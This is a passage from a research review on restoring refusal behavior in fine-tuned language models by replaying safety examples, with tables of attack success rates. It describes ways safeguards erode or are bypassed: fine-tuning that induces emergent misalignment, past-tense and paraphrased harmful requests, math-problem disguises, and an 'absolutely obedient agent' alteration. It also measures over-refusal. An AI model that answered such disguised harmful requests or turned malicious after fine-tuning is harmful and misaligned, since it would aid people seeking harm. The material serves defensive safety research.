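With k at 20, this share was 86% for Llama-2 and between 92% and 95% for Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen, even though the matrices have thousands of rows and columns. The gradient is therefore close to low-rank, meaning it changes the weights along only a few directions. The team also compared the main directions of the single pair's gradient with those of the average gradient over all the candidates. The overlap was between 0.85 and 0.94, where 1 means that the directions coincide. One example thus pushes the model in much the same direction as the full set would. When the team skipped training and moved the weights directly along the first 20 components, refusal returned to roughly its earlier level.

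The low rank is not very surprising. Each token contributes one rank-one component to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short example gives a low-rank gradient whatever it is about. The overlap is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the overlap for a harmless pair, and part of the similarity may come from features that all chat examples share. The direct change to the weights is better evidence because it changed what the model did. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a related repair that involves no training. It writes the starting model's refusal direction (the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts) into the fine-tuned model's weights.

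Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given some assumptions about the shape of the loss, the number of training steps needed depends on the rank of the problem, not the number of weights. This fits their observation that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within 10 epochs. The theorem covers only the loss on the rehearsed pair, so it can explain why the model learns that refusal quickly but not why it refuses other requests.

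Finally, they claim that the safety directions point nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples, so one safe update cancels the harmful ones, but they report no measurement of the angle. A result from Guo and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation, at least for damage from harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Greater resemblance to harmful gradients makes the damage worse, but much of it occurs even when the resemblance is low.

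### How well the one-example result holds up

Examples other than the chosen one also restore most of the lost refusal. Zhang and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR had risen from 0.0% to 95.2% after harmful fine-tuning, and tried to repair it with a single example at a time, one from each of the 11 categories. ASR fell to between 0.6%, with an example about illegal activity, and 16.4%, with one about malware. Three more general examples, including the chosen one, lowered it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Even the malware example reversed 83% of the increase in ASR, mostly for harms unrelated to malware. The method therefore works without careful selection, which only removes the last few points of ASR.

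One of their alternatives is hardly a safety example. When the selection algorithm searched a different public dataset, it picked the request "Tell me something bad" with the reply "I don't understand what you're asking for." Training on this pair brought both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 to 0.0%. The request names no particular harm and the reply gives no reason to refuse, so it is hard to see how a model could learn anything about harm from it. Training on the pair might restore an old habit of refusing, or teach the model to deflect awkward requests. Testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would help distinguish these explanations.

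Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. They measured usefulness on general knowledge, open-ended questions and the new tasks, where over-refusal rarely shows up. There is some reason to worry about it, because the model began to refuse harmless requests when they scaled up the direct change to the weights by more than about 1.2 times. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) did test its repaired models on the harmless prompts of XSTest, and found no over-refusal problem, since the original models refused most of the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks either, so their ASR scores of zero apply only to harmful requests made directly. With 330 prompts, a score of zero is also compatible with a true ASR of up to 0.9%.

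A more basic gap is that Zhang and colleagues tested their pair only on models already trained to refuse. If the pair works by reactivating that training, it should do little for a model that never learned to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for such models, which seems to support this, but those examples were a small part of a much larger dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on their pair alone. A fair test would be to teach a base model to follow instructions without any safety data, then train it on the same pair for the same 10 epochs. If ASR fell close to zero there as well, the argument for reactivation would be much weaker.

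Because of dilution, a developer who adds one refusal to thousands of task examples should not expect the result that Zhang and colleagues got. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, mixed 50 randomly chosen safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca examples and still measured an attack success rate (ASR) of about 51% on prompts strengthened with attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared their repair with Lisa, which adds safety data during fine-tuning. After training on database queries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 15.4% without protection and 12.0% with Lisa. Applying the single pair after training lowered the ASR to 0.0%.

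Guo and colleagues ran the closest independent check, using a few more examples. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one version of Llama, recovery lowered the score on a reading-comprehension benchmark by more than 10 points, although most other scores held steady or improved.

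They also lowered ASR without any training, by making each response begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry". They tested this on two versions of Llama-3.1 that had received extra refusal training before the harmless fine-tuning. ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 extra examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. Any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal, so a drop by itself proves little. The difference between the versions is more informative, because both were given the same opening words but the one with more refusal training recovered far more of its refusals.

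### Small datasets that reverse broad misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can damage more than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad output, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They measured it with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and then tried to reverse it by fine-tuning on good examples.

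A small number of examples nearly eliminated misaligned answers. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous response. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120.) The same amount of training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, left 0.5%. The team had produced the advice by prompting GPT-4o for correct answers to health questions, not for refusals.

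Wang and colleagues explain this as a form of reactivation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler features, and found one feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. If a few such features control the behavior, a little training may be enough to shift them back. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four open-weight models, where adjusting a single feature returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

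These results support the idea that a small dataset can restore a broad disposition, but they are indirect evidence about refusal. Harmless training data repairs emergent misalignment but often erodes refusal, so the two kinds of damage must differ in some important way. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light fine-tuning would fix other kinds of misalignment.

The main scores also made the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider range of tests, every type of misaligned behavior became less common, but some had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps. The choice of examples mattered most for writing insecure code, the behavior that had caused the misalignment. The model retrained on health advice still did this more often than the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops the bad behavior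 from spreading, while training on the original subject does more to undo what the model had learned.

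## New harmful requests and harm categories missing from the replay set

Papers often merge two claims. The first is that replaying safety examples teaches a model to refuse new requests about harms the replay set covers, and the second is that it also teaches the model to refuse requests about kinds of harm the set lacks. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim but very little for the second, because finding a test set with different prompts is easier than holding out a category of harm.

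### New requests after ordinary replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report the most detailed results on new requests. After mixing their 500 WildJailbreak examples into the training data for three successive tasks, they tested the final models on four sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the toxic part of OR-Bench. The table shows the ASR on each.

| Model and test set | Start | Plain | Supervised | Distillation | Both |
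|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HarmBench | 52.1% | 68.7% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 35.8% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B, JailbreakBench | 41.0% | 73.5% | 0.3% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, OR-Bench-toxic | 43.1% | 75.8% | 2.0% | 37.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 5.8% | 33.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 1.2% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
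| Llama-3-8B, JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench-toxic | 4.1% | 28.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The values for plain fine-tuning and the combined method are averages over six task orders, and the other values are averages over three, so small differences between columns mean little.

Memorization cannot explain these results. The four test sets together contain more harmful requests than the 350 in the replay set, so even a large undetected overlap would leave many test requests that were not in the replay set. Supervised replay still reduced ASR to 2.5% or less on every test set.

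Distillation replay reduced ASR less than supervised replay did, but its results are more revealing. The starting model had refused all 350 harmful requests in the replay set. After distillation, Mistral's ASR was slightly below the starting value in all eight rows. It should have fallen far below that value, as it did with supervised replay, if distillation had taught Mistral to refuse all harmful requests. Mistral still answered between 30% and 47% of the harmful test requests, so it seems to have kept much of its original behavior, including its faults, on requests outside the replay set. Comparing individual responses would show whether it also refused the same requests as before.

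Where supervised replay taught Mistral new refusals, the model may have learned to rely on the style of a request. The harmful examples in the replay set are direct requests, while the harmless ones come from a part of WildJailbreak that imitates the elaborate style of jailbreaks. A model could therefore fit the replay set by refusing direct requests and answering elaborate ones. It would also have to answer the task examples, but their format makes them easy to recognize. The requests in the four test sets are also direct and in English, so a model that relied on style in this way would do well on all of them.

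### Which categories the replay set covers

It is also unclear whether any of these tests involves a new harm category. HarmBench includes cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed HarmBench's copyright requests but don't break down their replay set by harm category. The set probably covers most common harms, because its 350 examples were sampled at random. The chance that n random examples miss a category with share s of the pool is (1 − s)ⁿ, so 350 examples would miss a category that makes up 1% of the pool only about 3% of the time.

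The sample was not fully random, however. For Mistral, the filter for requests that the starting model refused probably thinned out the kinds of harm that the model was worst at refusing, and it may have removed some entirely. Supervised replay nevertheless taught Mistral to refuse nearly all the requests that it used to answer. Some of those may well belong to harms that the replay set hardly touched. HarmBench labels its requests by category, so anyone who rebuilds the replay set from the published code could check this. (An exact copy may be impossible, because the code does not fix the version of the starting model used for filtering.)

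The table is therefore much stronger evidence about new requests than about new categories. Replay also did not beat the starting model on every set of requests. With both loss terms, Llama's ASR rose from 4.1% to 4.7% on OR-Bench-toxic but fell on the other three sets.

### Sampling evenly across harm categories

If refusal spreads easily from one harm category to another, it should hardly matter how the replay examples are distributed among categories. Pham and colleagues tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They took the safety examples from the 2,483 released by Bianchi and colleagues. These had no category labels, so the team used a language model to assign each one to one or more harm categories. They then compared random samples with samples that took equal numbers from each category.

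The researchers tested the models on 700 harmful prompts from 14 categories and scored the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37. The third column of scores in the table comes from balanced samples that include only harmful requests with refusals, not safe but cooperative answers.

| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only |
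|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

Balancing helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered the score from 1.48 to 1.32. By 500 examples the difference had disappeared. Pham and colleagues conclude that diverse categories are crucial for safety training to generalize to unseen harmful requests.

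The table doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because two different explanations predict the vanishing gap. Refusal may transfer across categories, so that balance stops mattering once the model has enough examples. Or large random samples may cover every category anyway. A category that makes up 1% of the pool will be missing from 22% of random samples of 150, but from fewer than 1% of samples of 500. The balanced samples may also have become more like the random ones as they grew, because 1,000 examples is 40% of the pool and the rarer categories may have run out.

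The results from the smallest samples weaken the case that coverage is crucial. A random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing a category with a 1% share, so balancing the categories should have helped most there, but it lowered the score by only 0.03. Perhaps 50 examples were too few to teach much, however well distributed. Even the gap at 150 examples is uncertain, because the two intervals slightly overlap. Limiting the balanced samples to refusals made more difference at 100 examples, lowering the score from 1.82 to 1.59, so the type of response may matter at least as much as the category.

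Pham and colleagues also tested a version that chose safety examples by their similarity to labeled examples from BeaverTails. It had the lowest harm scores of any method at 250 examples (0.73) and 1,000 examples (0.47). It may have worked because the test prompts also come from BeaverTails, so the chosen examples resembled them. But it did slightly worse than random sampling at 500 examples, and each of its scores comes from a single run.

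None of these experiments removes a category on purpose. The harm score is also an average over all 14 categories, so a complete failure in one of them could go unnoticed. Plotting each category's harm score against its number of training examples would be more informative. If refusal transfers well, the line should be nearly flat. The results also may not concern restoration at all, because the paper names the model as LLaMA 2 7B, which is the name of the base model rather than the safety-trained chat version. If it was the base model, it was learning to refuse for the first time, as in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments.

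### Removing a whole kind of harm

The single-example repairs in *Safety at One Shot* come close to testing whether refusal extends to missing harm categories, since one refusal from one category restored most refusals across the others. The best evidence from deliberately leaving a kind of harm out of a larger training set comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied requests to point at something in a picture, which the model answers with coordinates for a point or a box. A robot or a computer-using program might act on those coordinates. The researchers found that models often refuse a harmful question about a picture when it calls for a written answer, but give the coordinates when asked to mark the same thing.

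The tests cover three kinds of harmful requests. Direct harm requests include asking where in a room someone could take drugs without staff noticing. Social bias requests include asking which people in a photograph use drugs, when any answer would have to rely on a stereotype. Robot safety requests include asking which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it falls off and injures someone.

The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests with helpful answers, and ordinary pointing tasks. Two further runs also started from the original model, but one left out all the bias data and the other left out all the direct-harm data. No run included robot-safety data. The table gives the share of harmful pointing requests that each model refused, so higher is safer.

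| Safety data in training | Refusal examples | Direct harm | Social bias | Robot safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm and bias | 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Direct harm only | 70 | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| Bias only | 50 | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the missing kind of harm. Without bias data, refusal of biased requests rose by 58 points, about 75% of the rise with the full mixture. Without direct-harm data, refusal of direct-harm requests rose by 69 points, about 79% of the full rise. The models still answered most of the harmless pointing requests designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the higher refusal rates did not come from refusing every request to point.

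The transfer was incomplete and depended on which examples remained in the replay set. Direct-harm examples raised refusal of robot-safety requests to 82.9%, but bias examples raised it only to 25.6%. This is consistent with refusal spreading to similar requests, since injuring someone with a falling object is more like direct harm than stereotyping. Oddly, the full mixture did worse on robot safety than direct-harm data alone. The reason is unclear, because the full mixture also had more harmless examples and each mixture was used in only one training run.

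Part of the shortfall may come from having fewer examples rather than from the missing category. The runs with one kind of harm removed had 50 or 70 refusal examples instead of 120, and they also lost the harmless examples from the missing domain. To isolate the effect of the category, the team could have replaced the missing examples with the same number from the remaining domain.

Before the extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B already refused 88.8% of the biased requests and 78.0% of the direct-harm requests when they called for a written answer, so these results also don't show that the model learned to recognize a new kind of harm. It mainly had to learn to apply the same judgment to pointing. Safety replay can also build on existing judgment when the starting model already refuses requests in the missing category, which makes the comparison more useful than the difference in subject might suggest.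 But no new task had eroded the model's refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how well replay would have protected them.

Results within the robot-safety set also suggest that the model relied on judgment it already had. The original model refused 91.7% of written-answer requests that endangered people, but only 28.2% of those that endangered the robot and 40.0% of those that endangered property. After training on the full mixture, the model refused 97.2% of pointing requests that endangered people, 59.0% of those that endangered the robot, and 64.0% of those that endangered property. Refusal carried over best in the category that the original model already refused most often. But refusal rates for the robot and property also rose well above their original levels, so the training must have taught the model something new.

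Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* that refusal in a text model can extend to harmful requests absent from training. Their system, SafeSwitch, uses the model's internal activations to predict whether it is about to give a harmful response. One small trained network estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on a modified output layer that favors refusals. Harmful responses fell by about 80% on two safety benchmarks. However, a request absent from training can still belong to a harm category that training covered, and a separate detector works very differently from replay.

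### Safety data that make the model less safe

Replay can fail even on familiar harms if the safety data are poor. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed random samples from public safety datasets into the training data for seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples, and measured ASR on three sets of harmful requests. This is a different team from the one behind the single-example repairs. Fang and colleagues had tested two of the same datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, as alternatives to their own generated data. They made safety data 10% of the mixture and averaged the share of harmful responses over five tasks and four test sets. The two measures are not directly comparable, but both studies show that results depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

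| Study and model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% |
| Fang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% |
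| Fang and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% |

Training on BeaverTails made the model less safe in six of the seven rows. Gaps in its coverage are unlikely to explain this, because the BeaverTails prompts in Pham and colleagues' tests span 14 harm categories. Fang and colleagues' four test sets also included BeaverTails prompts, so part of the test came from the same source as those models' training data.

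The stored responses are a more likely cause. In another run, Zhang and colleagues used self-distillation, in which the model being trained rewrites the responses in the safety data. With BeaverTails, this lowered Llama's ASR from 59.2% to 21.5%, close to the 20.2% it reached with no safety data. Self-distillation helped Qwen less, and Mistral's ASR stayed above 80%, perhaps because Mistral's own responses to harmful requests were often already unsafe. A sample balanced by category and limited to refusals gave Llama an ASR of 27.9%, much lower than with the random sample, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of balance from that of removing poor responses.

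Aegis helped in every row except OLMo-2's. That model gave hardly any harmful responses after plain fine-tuning, so there was little safety to restore, and the Aegis responses may have been less cautious than its own. OLMo-2 is also the only one of Fang and colleagues' models whose original safety data are public. Replaying those data lowered the share of harmful responses from 0.95% to 0.60%, and replaying examples the model generated itself lowered it to 0.50%. On Llama, self-generated examples lowered the share from 6.3% to 0.6%, well below the result with Aegis. Fang and colleagues found that the generated examples were closer in meaning to the original safety data than the public datasets were. This suggests that replay works best when the examples resemble what the model first learned from, although the generated set also had the advantage of responses in the model's own style.

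The effect of replay also depends on the new task, so a developer can't assume that a replay set that works for one task will work for the next. With Aegis, Mistral's ASR fell from 75.6% to 16.4% after training on sentence completion, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% after training on code and from 67.5% to 66.7% after translation. Answer length may be one reason. If the loss averages over all the response tokens in a batch, a refusal counts for much more beside one-word answers than beside long programs or translated paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and length cannot explain all the results. Qwen's ASR fell from 20.7% to 3.2% after training on code with Aegis, but rose from 17.5% to 27.1% after training on short medical questions.

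### Requests that the model already refuses

A model may also learn more from some examples in a good dataset than from others. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful Aegis requests into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered. They replaced every stored response with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the requests differed between the two groups. All three models had a lower attack success rate after training with the hard requests than with the easy ones.

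This should happen because the cross-entropy loss produces a smaller gradient for a token when the model already gives that token high probability. A model that already begins its response with a refusal therefore learns little from another one. Training on a hard request also teaches the model a refusal it did not have before, which can bring ASR below its starting value.

*DataRx* turns this idea into a method for choosing examples. It takes the model's internal activations for a request paired with a response and measures whether they are closer to those for known refusals or to those for known harmful answers:

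s(d) = cos(h(d), Cᵣ) − cos(h(d), C_c)

Here h(d) is the activation for the pair d, Cᵣ is the average activation for 100 refusals, C_c is the average for 100 harmful answers, and cos is the cosine similarity. The method averages this score over all layers. It then subtracts the score for the model's own response from the score for the stored safe response, and selects the examples with the largest differences.

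To test whether the difference matters, the team compared this method with one that considered only how strongly the stored response signaled refusal. With 100 selected Aegis examples, considering the model's own response as well lowered Llama's average ASR from 3.4% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 4.7% to 1.8%. ASR fell for all three models with both datasets, but Mistral's was still 40.2% with BeaverTails.

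Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that revising a model's unsafe responses made the final model safer than discarding those examples did. Because unsafe responses usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, the researchers sampled equal numbers of difficult and easy examples when there were enough difficult ones.

Easy examples can be enough for refusal to extend to new requests. By this definition, every harmful request in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay set was easy at the start, yet supervised replay brought Mistral's ASR close to zero. Their proportion of safety data was about ten times that of Zhang and colleagues, and they gave it a large weight in the loss. An easy request can also become hard during fine-tuning, once the model starts to refuse less, and replaying it then counteracts that change. Hard examples therefore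 seem to make a small replay set more efficient, but they are not necessary.

The comparison of easy and hard requests also does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of harm category. A model's failures may cluster in a few kinds of harm, so choosing hard requests may partly mean adding examples from neglected categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that limited coverage may explain why adding more safety data sometimes raised ASR, but they did not test this. Comparing easy and hard requests within the same category would separate the two effects.

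### When one category fails

After replay, a model might refuse nearly all harmful requests except those about fraud. If the test has few fraud prompts, this failure could be due to chance, and when a dozen categories are compared, one is likely to look bad by luck. Testing the model on more fraud prompts is an easy way to find out.

The tester next compares these results with the starting model's. If the starting model answered the same fraud requests before fine-tuning, replay had no refusals to restore, and the model needs new safety training on fraud. If the starting model refused them, the tester should read the fraud examples in the replay set. As the results with BeaverTails show, poor stored responses can do more damage than having no safety data, and adding more of them would make the problem worse.

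If those responses are sound, two more training runs can show whether coverage is the problem. One adds, say, 50 fraud examples to the replay set, and the other adds 50 examples from categories the model already handles well, with the same mix of easy and hard requests and similar wording. If only the fraud examples help, refusal is not transferring well enough from the other categories. If both additions help about equally, the original replay signal was too weak, and a larger share or weight of safety data may be enough. If neither helps, the tester should keep the replay set fixed and change the new task, since a replay set that protects a model learning multiple-choice questions may barely protect one learning to write code.

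## Rewording, task format and context

If a model learned to refuse direct requests because of their form, it should refuse less often when the form changes but the harm stays the same. The change can be a few different words, a task template placed around the request, or a context that resembles the fine-tuning data.

### The same request in other words

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and added four versions of each: a paraphrase, an indirect question, a Chinese translation, and a mixture of English and Chinese. They prepared every version in advance so all five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) received the same text.

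The average attack success rate (ASR) hardly depended on the wording. Paraphrasing raised it slightly for GPT-4o, from 5.4% to 7.0%, and lowered it for the other four models. But the wording did affect which requests failed. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording and a harmful one in at least one other version. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because repeating the standard wording five times produced no new failures in the two models that the team checked.

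For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ASR was 14.9% in the standard wording, but 27.8% of the requests got a harmful response in at least one of the five versions. A test with one wording per request therefore misses many of the harmful requests that a model will answer. If the five versions had failed independently, the 27.8% would have been about 42%, so the failures cluster in certain requests. More wordings also give any model more chances to fail, so a replayed model's total means little without the starting model's total on the same versions.

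None of these models had gone through safety replay, so the results show how uneven refusal can be before any new fine-tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had already found that models often answered a harmful request put in the past tense after refusing the direct version. Zhou and colleagues show that some sensitivity to wording persisted in models released in 2025. They did not test past-tense requests, and their models are now at least a generation old, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains in the newest ones.

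Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran an experiment close to a replay test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested the model on 50 other requests reworded in the same way, counting a request as a failure if any of 20 attempts succeeded. They measured over-refusal on 100 borderline harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones.

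| Refusals in the training data | ASR on reworded requests | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The original model refused the direct versions, so it could already recognize these harms. A few hundred examples taught it to refuse in the new form, including requests that were not in the training data. The refusals also extended to harmless prompts, which suggests that the model learned partly to refuse by topic. The experiment does not show whether rehearsing one kind of rewording helps with another, the question that matters most to a developer who has rehearsed only direct requests.

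To answer that, a tester could adapt the graded rewriting that Xue and colleagues used for harmless prompts, but their more distant versions drop details of the original, and a harmful request that loses enough detail is no longer the same request. The instructions to the judge model should stay fixed while the test prompts vary, because their wording can change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model scored the same systems with 12 differently written instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For the harmless half of the test, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) provides about 10,000 prompts grouped into close paraphrases, which make it easy to see when a model answers one version and refuses another.

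### How a task template can become a cue for answering

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples that all share a template, such as a fixed instruction followed by a question and a space for the answer. In every task example, the right response is to answer. If the replay examples are in ordinary chat format, no training example puts a harmful request inside the template. The model can then fit the task and replay data equally well by refusing harmful requests everywhere, or by refusing them in ordinary chat and answering everything inside the template.

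In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect without replay. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a different template in each run, then tested each model with each template. The table gives ASR for three of the templates on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from four categories that fine-tuned models often answer. The plain template contains only the model's usual chat markers. The Alpaca template adds a standard sentence introducing the instruction, and the safety template adds a long instruction to be helpful and safe.

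| Template in training | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In each column, ASR is highest for the model trained with the same template. Training also does some damage under other templates, but much of the damage is specific to the template used in training. Even the safety instruction protected the model far less when it had also appeared in training, above thousands of math problems, than when it appeared only at test time. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, with an ASR of 27.0% when the safety template appeared in both training and testing and 4.5% when it appeared only in testing.

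Lyu and colleagues then added replay of the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues released. They put these examples in the same template as the math problems, so that the template alone was no longer a cue to answer. They tested the models on DirectHarm4 and on GSM-Danger, a set of 100 new prompts that begin like a math problem and end with a harmful request. The restored fractions below are calculated from their results, most of which come from single runs.

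| Template | Test requests | ASR start | ASR plain fine-tuning | ASR replay | Restored fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Direct | 2.8% | 11.0% | 0.3% | 1.30 |
| Plain | Math-shaped | 4% | 22% | 14% | 0.44 |
| Alpaca | Direct | 4.8% | 46.4% | 1.3% | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | Math-shaped | 4% | 41% | 13% | 0.76 |
| Safety | Direct | 0.8% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 0.88 |
| Safety | Math-shaped | 0% | 38% | 12% | 0.68 |

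Replay restored nearly all refusals of direct requests but only some refusals of requests written as math problems. The starting model had refused almost all requests of both kinds, so the difficulty of the math prompts can't explain the gap. The model seems to have learned from the task data to answer anything that looks like a math problem, and the direct requests in the replay set did not fully correct this. This is the clearest evidence so far that replay can restore refusal of requests written like the replayed examples while only partly restoring it for requests written like the task data.

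The experiment is small and uses a model from 2023. All 100 math-shaped prompts end in a version of the same request, for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior, so they test one harm in many disguises. They are also longer and less direct than the rehearsed requests, and the experiment does not separate the effects of length and indirectness from the effect of resembling a math problem. A control set with the request at the end of a long travel anecdote, for example, would help.

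The researchers' remedy is to fine-tune without a safety instruction and add one only when the model is in use. With the plain template in training and the safety template in testing, ASR on the math-shaped prompts was 5% without replay and 4% with it. Accuracy on the math problems was 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when the safety template was used in both training and testing. The method uses the same dependence on context, since the unfamiliar instruction moves the model away from the setting in which it learned to answer everything. It is less useful to developers who must use the exact prompt they trained on.

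### Rewriting safety examples to match the task

A more direct remedy is to make the replayed safety examples look like the task data. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite safety examples in the task data's format and style, then compared them with the same kind of examples in ordinary chat format. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat and seven tasks, including multiple-choice questions and sentence completion.

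ASR on a standard set of harmful instructions stayed at 0% after fine-tuning on each task with the usual prompts, so there was no lost safety to restore. Differences appeared when the researchers altered the task data to encourage obedience, as a malicious customer might. In one run, they altered a set of questions about everyday physical tasks in three ways and trained on all three versions together. ASR on the harmful instructions was 7.5% without safety examples, 27.9% with ordinary ones and 0.0% with rewritten ones. On a second set of harmful questions, which the starting model answered harmfully 19% of the time, the values were 54%, 54% and 4%, respectively.

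The method also worked on GPT-3.5. One alteration, an instruction to act as an absolutely obedient agent, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 56.0%. When safety examples made up 10% of the data, ASR fell to 23.9% with ordinary examples and to 0.0% with rewritten ones. For Llama-2, rewritten examples usually kept ASR below 5% even at 1% of the data, whereas under one alteration ordinary examples left it above 40% even at half the data. On 50 harmless XSTest prompts, rewritten examples led to more refusals than ordinary ones, but fewer than the starting model's 78%.

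In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with unaltered task data. They dispute the conclusion that ordinary task fine-tuning is safe, and suggest that Eiras and colleagues saw no damage because their model had strong initial safety and their learning rate was low. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the damage increased for most tasks, but task accuracy usually improved too, so a developer has a reason to choose the higher rate.

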